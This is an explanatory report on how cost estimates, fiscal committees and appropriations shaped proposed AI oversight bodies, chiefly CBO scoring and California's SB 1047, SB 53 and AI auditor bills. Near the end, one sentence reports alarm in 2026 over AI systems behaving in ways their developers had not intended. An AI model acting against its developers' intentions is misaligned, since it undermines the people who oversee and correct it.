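# How Cost Estimates and Appropriations Shape New AI Oversight Bodies

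## How lawmakers price a bill and where money can stop it

Laws on artificial intelligence often call for an oversight body: an agency, office, board or commission that supervises the companies building AI systems or the organizations using them. A legislature has to pass the law that sets up the body and also fund it, usually every year. Most legislatures connect these two decisions by pricing a bill before they vote on it, using an official forecast of what it would cost the government. People in Washington call this forecast a cost estimate or a score, and US state legislatures usually call it a fiscal note.

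A bill to create an AI oversight body can fail over money at four points. The sponsors may drop the new body once they learn the estimate. A fiscal committee, which judges cost rather than policy, may hold the bill or send it on without its expensive parts. The legislature may pass the law but not fund it, or it may fund the body for a few years and then withdraw the money. Legislatures differ in where they stop most of these bills. In the US Congress, a bill that only authorizes a new AI office faces few budget rules, and Congress decides whether to fund the office later, in the yearly spending bills. California reviews costs before the floor vote, when two fiscal committees decide the fate of hundreds of bills in a day.

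### Permission to spend, and money to spend

In US federal budgeting, an authorization is a law that creates a program or permits spending on it, while an appropriation is a law that supplies the money, usually for one year. H.R. 8516, a House bill to write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing center, into law, uses typical wording. In the text on Bill Sponsor, a bill-tracking site, the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) "shall establish" the center, subject to "the availability of appropriations". The director therefore can't establish it unless Congress provides the money.

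Drafters can write an authorization in several ways, according to the answers to common questions published by the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress. A bill may name a sum, authorize "such sums as may be necessary", or give an agency a task without mentioning money. Even when a bill doesn't mention money, CBO counts the cost of the resources the task uses, because employees who write a new report, for example, have less time for other work. This is the "opportunity cost" of the work left undone. If CBO thinks the agency already does the task or would do it anyway, it adds no significant cost.

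Discretionary spending is the money Congress provides through annual appropriation acts, and it usually covers agency salaries. Mandatory spending, also called direct spending, comes from other laws and usually needs no yearly vote; Social Security is an example. A law's wording determines which kind it creates. In its guide to budget terms, CBO contrasts "there is authorized to be appropriated", which leaves the funding to a later act, with "there is hereby appropriated", which provides the money immediately.

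Congress applies different rules to mandatory and discretionary spending. The Congressional Research Service's *Distinguishing Between Discretionary and Mandatory Spending* (2025) describes the barriers to new mandatory spending. A House rule bars bills that would increase it over six or eleven years, though a simple majority can waive the rule. A Senate rule bars bills that would add to the deficit, and waiving it requires three-fifths of senators. A separate law can trigger automatic cuts in other mandatory programs. These barriers don't apply to a bill that only authorizes discretionary spending, because such a bill spends nothing by itself. Sponsors who want guaranteed money for an AI office therefore have a harder bill to pass, and most settle for an authorization. A reconciliation bill can provide mandatory money faster because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but the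 Byrd rule limits it to budgetary matters. Recent reconciliation bills have funded ordinary agencies such as the Internal Revenue Service.

Tax money and fee money also follow different rules. A US state's General Fund is its main pot of tax money, and a new AI office competes for it with schools, prisons and health care. Fees usually go into special funds that state law reserves for a purpose. Federal accounts have a comparable category, offsetting collections, which pay for a particular program. CBO's example is the Fish and Wildlife Service, which charges for permits to import or export some game animals and uses the fees to cover the program's costs. The service may spend those fees only because annual appropriation acts allow it. Civil penalties are even less useful to a regulator because they generally count as revenue for the Treasury, so an AI agency could not plan to fund itself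 with the fines it imposes.

### One employee, five years, $1 million

The Congressional Budget Act of 1974 requires CBO to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full House or Senate committee approves. CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* puts the number of these estimates at 600 to 800 a year, plus about 400 for House bills on a fast track for uncontroversial measures. The estimates are advisory. CBO notes in its account of the process that it makes no recommendations and that the Budget Committees enforce the budget rules.

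Committee staff ask CBO for preliminary figures while they are still drafting a bill, and sponsors sometimes change the proposal in response. CBO keeps those figures confidential until the proposal is public. If sponsors dropped an oversight office at this stage, it would not appear in the published estimates, so any count of offices lost to cost is probably too low.

H.R. 9466, the AI Development Practices Act of 2024, is a simple example of how CBO prices a bill. It would have had NIST work with public and private organizations on voluntary guidelines for developing and assessing AI systems, and report to Congress within 18 months. CBO's *H.R. 9466, AI Development Practices Act of 2024* (2024) assumes that NIST would need one person, at a cost of $270,000 in 2025. Over five years that comes to $1.35 million, or about $1.43 million if costs rise by 3 percent a year. CBO's tables use whole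 millions, so the published figure is $1 million over 2025–2029. The bill would not have provided this money itself, so NIST could have spent it only if Congress appropriated it in another law.

The same method produced an estimate of $3 million for H.R. 9720, a bill on reporting AI security incidents. CBO's *H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) assumes three NIST employees at $250,000 each a year. Three people would cost $3.75 million over five full years, even before inflation, so CBO seems to have expected a slow start. Its estimate for 2025 is below $500,000, compared with $750,000 for three people working a full year.

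Headcount is a poor guide to a bill's cost when the work also needs equipment. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would have federal agencies identify foreign entities that illicitly access American AI models to copy them, and have the Commerce Department warn the models' owners. CBO's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) assumes the equivalent of five full-time employees but puts the cost at $35 million over 2026–2031, or $7 million a year from 2027. At $270,000 each, five people would account for only $1.35 million of the annual cost. Most of the rest presumably pays for the online platforms on which agencies would collect and share threat reports.

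CBO calculates differently when a bill names a sum. H.R. 5351, which the House Science Committee approved 33–0 in June 2026, would expand AI education programs at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal funder of basic research. The bill creates no oversight body, but it authorizes enough money to illustrate how an authorization turns into spending. It authorizes $1,055 million a year for five years. CBO assumed that Congress would appropriate the full amount, then estimated how quickly it would be spent based on the record of similar programs.

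| Fiscal year | Authorized ($ million) | Estimated outlays ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1,055 | 42 |
| 2028 | 1,055 | 359 |
| 2029 | 1,055 | 644 |
| 2030 | 1,055 | 823 |
| 2031 | 1,055 | 907 |
| Total | 5,275 | 2,775 |

An appropriation gives an agency budget authority, which is permission to commit money. The agency then takes on an obligation, such as a signed grant, and the outlay occurs when it pays. NSF would have to invite applications, choose among them and pay the winners over several years, so it would spend only 4 percent of its 2027 budget authority that year. CBO expects another $2.1 billion to be spent after 2031, which leaves roughly $400 million of the $5,275 million authorized that NSF would never spend. Someone could therefore call H.R. 5351 a $42 million bill by quoting the first year's outlays or a $5.3 billion bill by quoting the authorizations. A regulator would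 spend faster because most of its budget is salaries, which it pays from the month staff start.

CBO often gives no figure for discretionary spending. In December 2024, it published its estimates for a batch of bills in short tables. CBO's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) for the Senate Commerce Committee lists six bills with AI in their titles, and its 2024 counterpart for the House Science Committee lists five. For all eleven, the entry under spending subject to appropriation is "Not estimated". H.R. 9497 authorized $10 million for an AI center at NIST, but CBO did not estimate how or when NIST would spend it. S. 3312 came closest to a full oversight regime. Under that bill, the Commerce Department would have issued testing standards, operators of the most critical systems would have certified that they met them, and violators would have faced civil penalties.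 CBO did not estimate the cost of the staff needed for these binding standards, although it had estimated the cost of one employee to write voluntary guidelines.

### How a state agency shapes the price of its own duties

CBO makes its own estimates, often by analogy with existing federal programs. State legislatures rely more on the agencies that a bill would affect. The staff who write a fiscal note typically send the bill to each of those agencies and ask what they would need to carry it out. Each agency estimates the cost of staff, contracts, computer systems and legal work. The fiscal staff question these estimates, add them up and publish a total by year and by fund. In California, the consultants of the two Appropriations Committees do this as part of their bill analyses.

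An agency has some power over a bill because it knows its own workload better than anyone who might challenge its cost estimate. Suppose a bill tells a department to receive incident reports from AI developers. The department has to guess how many reports will arrive, how long each will take to read, whether a junior analyst or a lawyer should read them, and whether the old database will do. A department that wants the job, or whose governor wants the bill, can make modest assumptions and call the cost absorbable, meaning that existing staff and money will cover it. If its managers dislike the bill, or fear getting the duty without the funds, they can make cautious assumptions and ask for a new unit. Both replies may be honest, because nobody has run the program yet and a wide range of guesses is defensible.

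California analysts also look for cost pressure, a likely demand for future money that the bill does not require. For example, a bill might set up an AI advisory board that meets four times a year at almost no cost. An analyst could still expect the board to ask for staff, or a later legislature to face pressure to fund the board's recommendations. A bill's official cost estimate therefore depends partly on judgments about future budgets, since cost pressure raises the estimate and treating a cost as absorbable lowers it.

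Small differences in those judgments matter because the thresholds are low. California's Senate committee sets a bill aside once it would cost the General Fund $50,000 in a year. At the federal rate of $270,000 per employee per year, $50,000 pays for less than ten weeks of one person's work.

### What the estimate leaves out

A CBO cost estimate compares federal spending and revenue under a bill with federal spending and revenue under current law. If an AI testing office prevented a wave of fraud, the comparison would not include the benefit to the people it spared. By long-standing convention, CBO also leaves out most effects on the wider economy. The estimate therefore includes the full cost of an oversight body's staff but omits most of the harm they might prevent. CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, and CBO (2025) lists broad legislative language among the common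 reasons an estimate may be wrong. AI bills tend to contain a lot of such language because they leave the details to regulators.

A bill's cost estimate also mostly leaves out companies' costs. A post from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, suggests that complying with AI laws could cost billions of dollars across the economy, though it calls estimates of compliance costs "notoriously unreliable".

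Congress made a partial exception in the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995. Under the act, a mandate is generally a duty or prohibition that federal law places on someone outside the federal government. CBO has to identify the mandates in a bill and say, if it can, whether their direct costs reach an annual threshold. In CBO's example of a minimum wage increase, the direct cost is the extra pay that employers provide, regardless of who ultimately bears it. For mandates on state, local and tribal governments, the threshold is $50 million, adjusted for inflation, in the mandate's first year or any of the next four, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act*. In 2025 the adjusted threshold was $103 million for those governments and $206 million for the private sector, according to CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of an Amendment in the Nature of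 a Substitute* (2025). The private-sector threshold for 2026 is $214 million.

Exceeding the cost threshold has different consequences for mandates on state and local governments than for mandates on firms. If a bill places a costly mandate on states or localities without paying for it, a member of Congress can object to considering the bill, and the chamber then votes on whether to proceed. The Congressional Research Service's *Unfunded Mandates Reform Act* describes this as the act's only control beyond supplying information. For mandates on firms, the act provides only information. A federal AI law could cost developers several billion dollars a year without facing a procedural obstacle under the act, but a law requiring every state to set up its own AI inspectorate might face one.

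H.R. 9466 contained no mandate, since its guidelines were voluntary. The model theft bill contains one, because American companies would have to screen for and block dealings with newly sanctioned parties, but CBO expects few cases and a cost well below the threshold. CBO could not determine whether the cost of S. 3312's certification duty would exceed the threshold, because the duty depended on standards that the Commerce Department had yet to write. Bills that create regulators will often have this problem, since the regulator's purpose is to write rules that do not exist yet.

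When fees on an industry pay for its regulator, taxpayers don't bear the cost, but CBO counts it as a burden on firms under the mandate test. In the same Senate table, CBO considered a bill on orbital debris that would give work to the Federal Communications Commission, which charges fees to the firms it regulates. If the commission raised its fees to cover the work, CBO would add the increase to the cost of a private-sector mandate.

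### California's suspense file

In California, a bill's cost estimate determines where it goes next. *Considering fiscal measures and the suspense file process*, by the lobbyist Chris Micheli, describes the steps. The Legislative Counsel, who drafts bills for the legislature, marks those with a cost to the state as "fiscal". In each house, a fiscal bill goes to the Appropriations Committee after the policy committees finish with it. Most fiscal bills then go on the suspense file, a list of bills above a cost threshold that each Appropriations Committee decides together on one day.

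The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure* for 2025–26 set the threshold at $50,000 in any single year from the General Fund, or $150,000 from a special fund. The California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *2025-26 Committee Rules* set it at $150,000 from any source.

Some of the detailed rules directly affect oversight bodies. The Senate committee includes cost pressures in a bill's total and ignores "any offsetting revenues", so a bill creating a regulator that would recover every dollar through fees still goes to suspense. The committee also prices a pilot program as if it ran statewide. In the Assembly, a bill whose main purpose is to create a commission, a task force or a study generally goes to suspense whatever it costs.

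Witnesses may speak only when the committee first hears the bill, and only about money. CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025) includes a transcript of one such hearing, on August 18, 2025, when the committee had 285 measures on its agenda. Three could move on directly, and legislators had waived their right to present the rest. The chair, Anna Caballero, explained that the committee did not consider policy and would look very critically at any bill with future costs, because the state expected to make cuts in later years. The lead witness against AB 495, a bill on who may care for the children of absent parents, framed his constitutional objection in fiscal terms. He argued that the bill was unconstitutional and that the state and school districts would have to pay for the resulting lawsuits. Caballero thanked him for keeping to the fiscal issues.

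The committee decides later, at a hearing where it only votes. Assembly rules allow no testimony at that stage, and the bill's author need not attend. CalMatters (2025), a nonprofit newsroom, called it the legislature's "most secretive and fast-paced biannual hearing", with little explanation from the chairs who reject the bills. Buffy Wicks, who chairs the Assembly committee, did give a general reason in May 2025, before her committee took up any bills that day. She said it was not a year for "developing new offices, new agencies, new departments", which is what a bill to create an AI oversight body would do.

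The committee can pass a bill on the suspense file, pass it with amendments, or hold it. Holding a bill normally ends its progress for the year, but *Frequently Asked Questions about Appropriations Committees’ Actions* (Micheli, 2024) describes a newer label, "2-year bill", for a held measure that may come back in the second half of the session. Amendments matter most for an oversight body. Committee staff negotiate them with the bill's author before the hearing, often to reduce the cost, and a new office is an obvious cut. If the office is removed, the bill reaches the floor with its duties on companies in place but no new body to supervise them.

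The number of bills explains the lack of debate. Both committees cleared their suspense files on August 13, 2026. *Final Suspense Hearings Clear the Way for End-of-Session Action* (Szigeti, 2026) counts 293 measures in the Assembly committee and 561 in the Senate committee. At one minute each, the Senate bills alone would take more than nine hours. The state school boards association's *Legislature's Appropriations Committees hold critical suspense hearings* (CSBA, 2026) gives 566 for the Senate, while a rural counties' group's *Senate and Assembly Appropriations Committees Act on Nearly 700 Bills* (RCRC, 2026) gives a total of only about 700 for both committees.

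AI bills had mixed results that day. SB 951 would require employers to give notice when technology displaces workers. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026) shows that senators voted 7–0 in May to place the bill on the committee's suspense file. In August, it came off the Assembly's suspense file as well. AB 2545, which concerned a report on AI's effects on the labor force, died in the Senate committee. An outsider cannot tell from the vote whether cost was the reason.

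### The appropriation, and the years after it

Even when a bill becomes law, it often provides no money for staff. In Congress, that money has to come from one of twelve annual appropriations bills. The Appropriations Committee divides an overall limit among twelve subcommittees, so an AI office competes with every other program in its subcommittee's share. The amounts can be small beside the parent agency's budget. According to a letter to House appropriators on the website of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), CAISI was allocated $10 million, out of $1.85 billion for NIST. Authorization does not entitle an office to money, but where no authorizing law exists, an appropriations act can itself give an agency the authority to carry on an activity, and an office may operate that way for years.

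Late appropriations hurt new bodies more than existing ones. When Congress misses the October 1 start of the fiscal year, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that typically funds programs at the previous year's level. An office that Congress has authorized but never funded had no money the previous year, so it typically gets none under the stopgap.

Congress can cut an office's budget without changing the law that created the office. For discretionary programs, it can provide less money the next year. It can also act during the year through a rescission, which cancels budget authority that an agency has received but not yet committed. New offices are exposed to rescissions because they hire slowly, and money set aside for unfilled posts is still uncommitted.

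## California's frontier AI bills, 2024–2025: the agency that was removed

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of the most powerful AI models, often called frontier models, to guard against catastrophic harm. The bill would have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee them. In August the Assembly's fiscal committee passed the bill with amendments that eliminated the office, and in September Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, gave the work to existing departments. Newsom signed it in 2025, and the state then had to fund duties whose cost legislators had estimated before moving them from one department to another.

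### What the Frontier Model Division would have done

SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and to some models built from them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The Attorney General could have sued developers that broke the rules.

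The Division's main job was to read what developers sent in and report possible violations to the Attorney General. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the plan as of June 2024. Developers would send the Division their safety protocols, any changes to them within ten business days, and a certification of compliance every year. They would report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours. The Division would review the certifications and publish anonymized safety reports.

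Two other duties would have given the Division influence over the law. From 2027 it would have updated the computing threshold each year, so that the law kept covering the most dangerous models as training methods changed. It would also have accredited auditors, and from 2028 developers would have needed a certificate from one of them to release a covered model. Smaller tasks included drafting model jury instructions and issuing guidance on which AI incidents might amount to a state of emergency. Little of this work was clerical, and the Division would have needed staff who could judge whether a company's tests were good enough. AI companies hire people with the same skills.

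Legislators moved the Division to a different agency before they removed it from the bill. The spring text, analyzed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), put it in the Department of Technology. By June it was in the department's parent, the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models. The Governor would appoint three members, one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, and legislative leaders would appoint the other two.

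Developers were supposed to fund the Division, which could charge them fees to cover its reasonable costs, including a fee for each certification. If the Division cost $10 million a year and five companies filed certifications, each company would owe $2 million, at most 2 percent of what it had spent on computing to train one covered model.

The fees would not have made the Division independent of the yearly budget, however. The California Legislature's *CA SB1047* would have put them in a new Frontier Model Division Programs Fund, which the Division could spend only after an appropriation. Legislators could therefore have left the fees unspent. The Division would also have needed staff before the first certifications arrived, so its start-up money would probably have had to come from another source, most likely the General Fund. The fees also did not help the bill in committee, because offsetting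 revenue does not count under the Senate's fiscal rules.

### Two trips through the suspense file

SB 1047 went to the suspense file in both houses. The Senate committee voted 7–0 on May 6, 2024 to put it there, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*. That vote is little evidence of how much the bill would cost, because the Senate's threshold is so low that the cost of a single technical employee could have exceeded it.

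A later estimate gives a rough idea of what a dedicated AI regulator might cost in California. In January 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, reviewed a proposed ballot measure to create a commission overseeing certain frontier AI companies. It expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, generally covered by fees, assessments and penalties. The commission's design differed from the Frontier Model Division's, so the figure is only a guide to scale.

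The Senate committee took up SB 1047 again on May 16, and the full Senate later passed the bill 32–1. The bill still included the Division when the Assembly's privacy committee examined it in June. Senators on a fiscal committee therefore had a chance to cut the new office because of its cost, but kept it.

The Assembly committee decided differently. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* dates the committee's analysis to August 5. The committee placed the bill on its suspense file on August 7 and passed it as amended, 11–3, on August 15. The new text appeared on August 19, so for four days the public could read summaries of the amendments but not the amendments themselves.

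Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *Suspense File* (2024) lists each bill's number, author, subject and August 15 result, such as "Do pass as amended" or "Hold in committee", but gives no reason for removing the Division. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quotes Wiener as saying that the amendments addressed "core concerns from industry leaders" and made adjustments for open-source developers. Besides eliminating the Division, the amendments replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones and changed the legal standard that developers had to meet.

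Wiener gave a more specific reason for eliminating the Division in his press release. He argued that the Attorney General's office had always been the bill's enforcer, so removing the Division simplified the structure without making it much harder to hold bad actors accountable. This is only partly convincing, because the Division was supposed to read the certifications and spot violations. The Attorney General would have brought the lawsuits under either version, and the civil penalties for breaking the safety rules didn't depend on the Division. But without it, the Attorney General's lawyers would have had to find violations themselves or wait for a whistleblower. Neither of Wiener's explanations mentioned the cost to the state.

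California Legislature's *SB 1047*, in the version that both houses passed, divided the Division's duties between GovOps and the Attorney General. GovOps would write the regulations updating the computing threshold, along with rules for audits. The Attorney General would receive developers' incident reports and statements of compliance, which the Division's staff would have read. The bill kept the Board of Frontier Models and expanded it from five members to nine, although the Board no longer had a Division to supervise. The Board would sit inside GovOps, independent of the Department of Technology, and would have to approve GovOps's regulations before they took effect.

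### The veto was about which models to regulate

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His main objection was that the bill singled out models by their size and expense. He wrote that it would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He also warned that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

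None of these objections concerns the state's costs. The Division had been removed from the bill six weeks earlier, so its budget could hardly have been an objection. If anything, following Newsom's argument would require a more expensive regulator. SB 1047 would have covered only a handful of companies that could afford $100 million training runs. A law based on how people use AI would cover hospitals, banks, employers and many smaller developers, so the state would need more staff to supervise them.

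On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a working group of experts to advise on rules for frontier models. Its final report, in June 2025, discussed transparency, how companies should report harmful events to regulators, and how to decide which developers the rules should cover. Wiener drew on the report for SB 53.

### Eight positions the Department of Justice could not absorb

SB 53 required less of developers than SB 1047 had. They would publish their safety protocols and report on new models before or at release, but they wouldn't need to show that a model posed no unreasonable risk. The bill did not create a Frontier Model Division or a Board. Under its July 2025 text, the Attorney General would receive incident reports from companies and the public, review those from companies, publish an annual summary, and sue violators. The Attorney General could also update the definition of a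 "large developer" by regulation.

Giving these duties to an existing department would still cost money. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), prepared for the committee's August 20 hearing, put the cost to the Attorney General's Department of Justice (DOJ) in the low millions of dollars a year. The department expected to need about $1.1 million in the 2025–26 fiscal year and $2 million a year after that. The first-year figure is lower, presumably because the law would take effect in January, halfway through the fiscal year.

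The money would pay for outside consultants and eight positions in the department's Consumer Protection Section: attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. The total works out to $250,000 per position, close to what the Congressional Budget Office assumes for AI staff at a federal agency. DOJ told the committee it could carry out the bill only if the legislature appropriated more money. Its estimate was more than 13 times the Assembly's suspense threshold.

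SB 53's other large cost was for planning CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for researchers that SB 1047 had also proposed. A consortium inside GovOps would design the cluster and report to the legislature by January 1, 2027. GovOps estimated that this would cost $2.5 million, mainly for contractors, because the deadline left little time to hire. That would be more than the cost of enforcing the bill for a year. The committee's analyst noted that GovOps could not break the figure down, and gave a wider range of high hundreds of thousands to low millions of dollars.

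The analyst also listed several costs without estimating their totals. If the University of California ran CalCompute, it might need significant state funding, though private donations could cover some of it. The Labor Commissioner might have to handle whistleblower complaints. The resulting court cases would cost roughly $1,000 an hour per courtroom.

Despite the estimate, the Assembly committee let SB 53 through. It had no separate agency to remove.

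### The September rewrite

The August analysis estimated the cost of a version of the bill that never became law. In early September, after the fiscal committees had finished with the bill, Wiener and his colleagues rewrote much of it. According to a floor analysis for the California Legislature, the September 5 amendments directed reports of critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes, wildfires and other disasters.

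Developers must now report most incidents to OES within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent threat, they must tell law enforcement within 24 hours, according to another California Legislature analysis. Choosing OES makes some sense because it already runs the state's cybersecurity center and handles emergencies every day, while DOJ mostly investigates and sues after something has gone wrong. But OES had no staff for regulating AI either.

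The Attorney General also lost the power to redefine which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology instead advises the legislature on changes, which require another bill. The table compares who would have done the main oversight jobs in each version of the two bills.

| Task | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive incident reports | Frontier Model Division | Attorney General | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |
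| Update the law's scope | Frontier Model Division | GovOps, with the Board's approval | Attorney General | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology |
| Oversee outside audits | Division accredits auditors | GovOps writes audit rules | Attorney General receives summaries | No audit duty |
| Sue violators | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

SB 53 also lost its audit requirement between the August 20 hearing and the final text. The earlier version would have required large developers, from January 1, 2030, to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol and sent the Attorney General a short summary within 30 days. Under the enacted law, a developer must describe the extent to which it used outside evaluators, but it may choose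 not to use any.

Cost to the state is an unlikely reason for dropping the audit duty. Developers would have hired and paid the auditors. The state would only have had to receive a few summaries a year, mention them in an annual report and occasionally fine an auditor up to $10,000, and none of that would have started for more than four years. The August analysis lists no separate cost for the duty. The rewrite that removed it also changed who received incident reports and who could update the law's scope, so the duty was more likely dropped in a wider negotiation over the text. Legislators revived the idea in bills to register AI auditors during the same two-year session.

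### What the state paid for in 2026–27

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, but funding for its new staff had to wait for the state budget year that began in July. For the first six months, DOJ had duties it had said it could not carry out without more money.

Newsom's January 2026 budget proposal included DOJ's eight positions, with $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year afterward. It would also give OES two positions and $618,000 a year. The OES staff would build a way for developers and the public to report critical incidents, and a confidential channel for developers to submit summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. All the money would come from the General Fund.

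The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) for March 5 compared these requests with the estimates legislators had when they voted on the bills. DOJ's request was roughly in line with the estimates, but OES's request for SB 53 was not, because the late amendments had kept OES's costs out of the bill's estimate.

| | Estimate in August 2025 | Plan for the 2026–27 budget |
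|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | 8 positions; $1.1 million, then $2 million a year | 8 positions; $2.2 million, then $2.1 million a year |
| Office of Emergency Services | Not included | 2 positions; $618,000 a year |
| CalCompute consortium | $2.5 million in total | Nothing |

Moving incident reporting to OES seems to have raised the total cost. DOJ's original eight positions were partly for setting up incident reporting and reviewing the reports. After that work went to OES, DOJ still asked for eight positions and slightly more money. The two departments' combined yearly cost rose to about $2.7 million, from $2 million in the August estimate. DOJ may have had good reasons for its request, since it kept the enforcement work and nobody knows how many cases there will be, but the Assembly's fiscal committee never had the chance to ask about them.

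The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) for May 28 recommended approving both requests as proposed, and the Assembly Budget Committee's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* did the same. Newsom signed the $351.7 billion budget on June 29, as StateScoop's *Digital identity, IT modernization and procurement feature in California's new budget* (2026) reported. Because the Governor's plan and both houses' plans included $618,000 for OES, the office most likely received that amount.

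The sum was small for OES, which had about 1,900 positions and a proposed budget of $3 billion. In the same list of requests, the office sought three positions and $668,000 a year to help cities and counties plan for rescuing pets in evacuations. Two people can run a reporting system and read the reports, but they would struggle to investigate several serious incidents at once and can't test a frontier model themselves.

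The state could also pay for AI enforcement from outside the General Fund. To enforce AB 853, another 2025 AI law, which covers the labeling of AI-generated content, the budget proposal included four DOJ positions and $1.2 million a year from the Unfair Competition Law Fund. This fund holds penalties and settlements from consumer protection cases, and the Attorney General may use it to bring more of them. But the state can also borrow from a special fund like this to support the rest of the budget. It borrowed $280 million from this one for the General Fund over two years, and budget staff expected the fund's balance to fall from $216 million at the end of 2024–25 to $1.9 million in 2026–27.

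### CalCompute without an appropriation

CalCompute is the only part of SB 53 that takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it. The Attorney General and OES have to do their jobs under the law even if they get no extra money. SB 1047's final version put the same condition on CalCompute. The condition makes a bill easier to pass, since legislators can support the project without committing the state to its cost, but it also lets them stop the project later by not funding it.

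SB 53 calls for a 14-member consortium, with eight members appointed by the Secretary of Government Operations. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for CalCompute, says on its website that the consortium can't form until the legislature provides funding. CalCompute was dropped from the state budget during the May 2026 review, when the Governor revises the January proposal.

An outside group then formed its own consortium. Daniel Romo, its director, told StateScoop that the group had already been working with GovOps and went ahead with the agency's blessing (*California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace*, 2026). The consortium includes researchers from seven California universities and plans to finish a report by January 1, 2027, the deadline in the law. The report will cover the computing resources California already has, who needs more, and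 how institutions could share them.

CalCompute, a nonprofit that describes itself as separate from the government, asked donors for about $13,700 toward the report: $3,700 for access to language models and $10,000 for rented computing power. That is roughly 0.5% of the $2.5 million GovOps expected to spend. The comparison favors the volunteers, because their appeal covers only research tools, while GovOps's figure included staff and contractors. Still, it suggests that a basic report could cost much less than GovOps assumed.

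The state gives up some control by leaving the work to volunteers. Under SB 53, officials would have chosen the consortium's members, and the legislature would have received its report through GovOps. The volunteers chose themselves, and without an appropriation the law doesn't make anyone accountable for their work. *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in the state's public tracker of agency reports, still lists the CalCompute report as due from GovOps on January 1, 2027.

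In September 2026, amid alarm over AI systems behaving in ways their developers had not intended, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. According to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order revived parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed. An executive order doesn't have to go through the suspense file, but it can't appropriate money, so the legislature will still need to fund any new regulator that comes out of those plans.

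GovOps's recommendations for AI safety legislation, published on November 16, include a publicly owned CalCompute that independent researchers could use to test advanced models. GovOps suggests funding it with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organizations, which are private or nonprofit assessors that the government would designate to evaluate AI systems. The surcharge would avoid drawing on the General Fund, but it would raise money only if developers bought these evaluations. SB 53 doesn't require them to, because legislators removed its audit requirement in 2025.

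## Registering AI auditors in California, 2025–2026

SB 53 would have made large developers hire outside auditors, but California had no rules on who could work as an AI auditor. Two other bills from the same session were meant to set such rules. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a public register of auditors. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed that the state designate especially capable assessors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs) in later versions. The Senate Appropriations Committee stopped both bills in 2025, and Newsom signed both on September 9, 2026. By then legislators had moved the register's deadline from 2027 to 2029, and had added a new state commission to SB 813 and then removed it.

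### A register, a fee and a complaints form

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes the register as Bauer-Kahan proposed it in July 2025. Before doing a "covered audit", an AI auditor would have to enroll with GovOps and pay a fee. The auditor would also submit contact details, the kinds of AI system it audits, any certifications, a description of its services in up to 200 words, and the procedure it follows. GovOps would publish this information on its website, where the public could also report misconduct. It would keep each report while the auditor stayed enrolled and for ten years afterward.

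The bill also set rules of conduct for auditors. An auditor could have no financial interest in the company it audited apart from its pay, and it couldn't take a job there within 12 months of finishing the audit. But enrollment didn't test competence, and GovOps would pass misconduct reports to other agencies when they needed them for enforcement.

A covered audit was one that state law required an independent third party to carry out. California had no such law for AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) noted the following July that the state still hadn't enacted one. If the register had opened in 2027 as planned, there might have been no auditors required to join.

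### GovOps's estimate of $5–10 million a year

GovOps told the Senate committee that the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, depending on how complex the website was. It said the work would include building the enrollment and reporting system, administering the program, managing data, handling complaints, coordinating enforcement and looking after the fund that held the fees.

It gave no figure for any of these items. The committee's analysis doesn't specify how many people GovOps would hire or how it would split the cost between fees and the General Fund. It also doesn't separate start-up costs from recurring ones, although building a website is mostly a one-time task. GovOps didn't break down its CalCompute estimate that week either.

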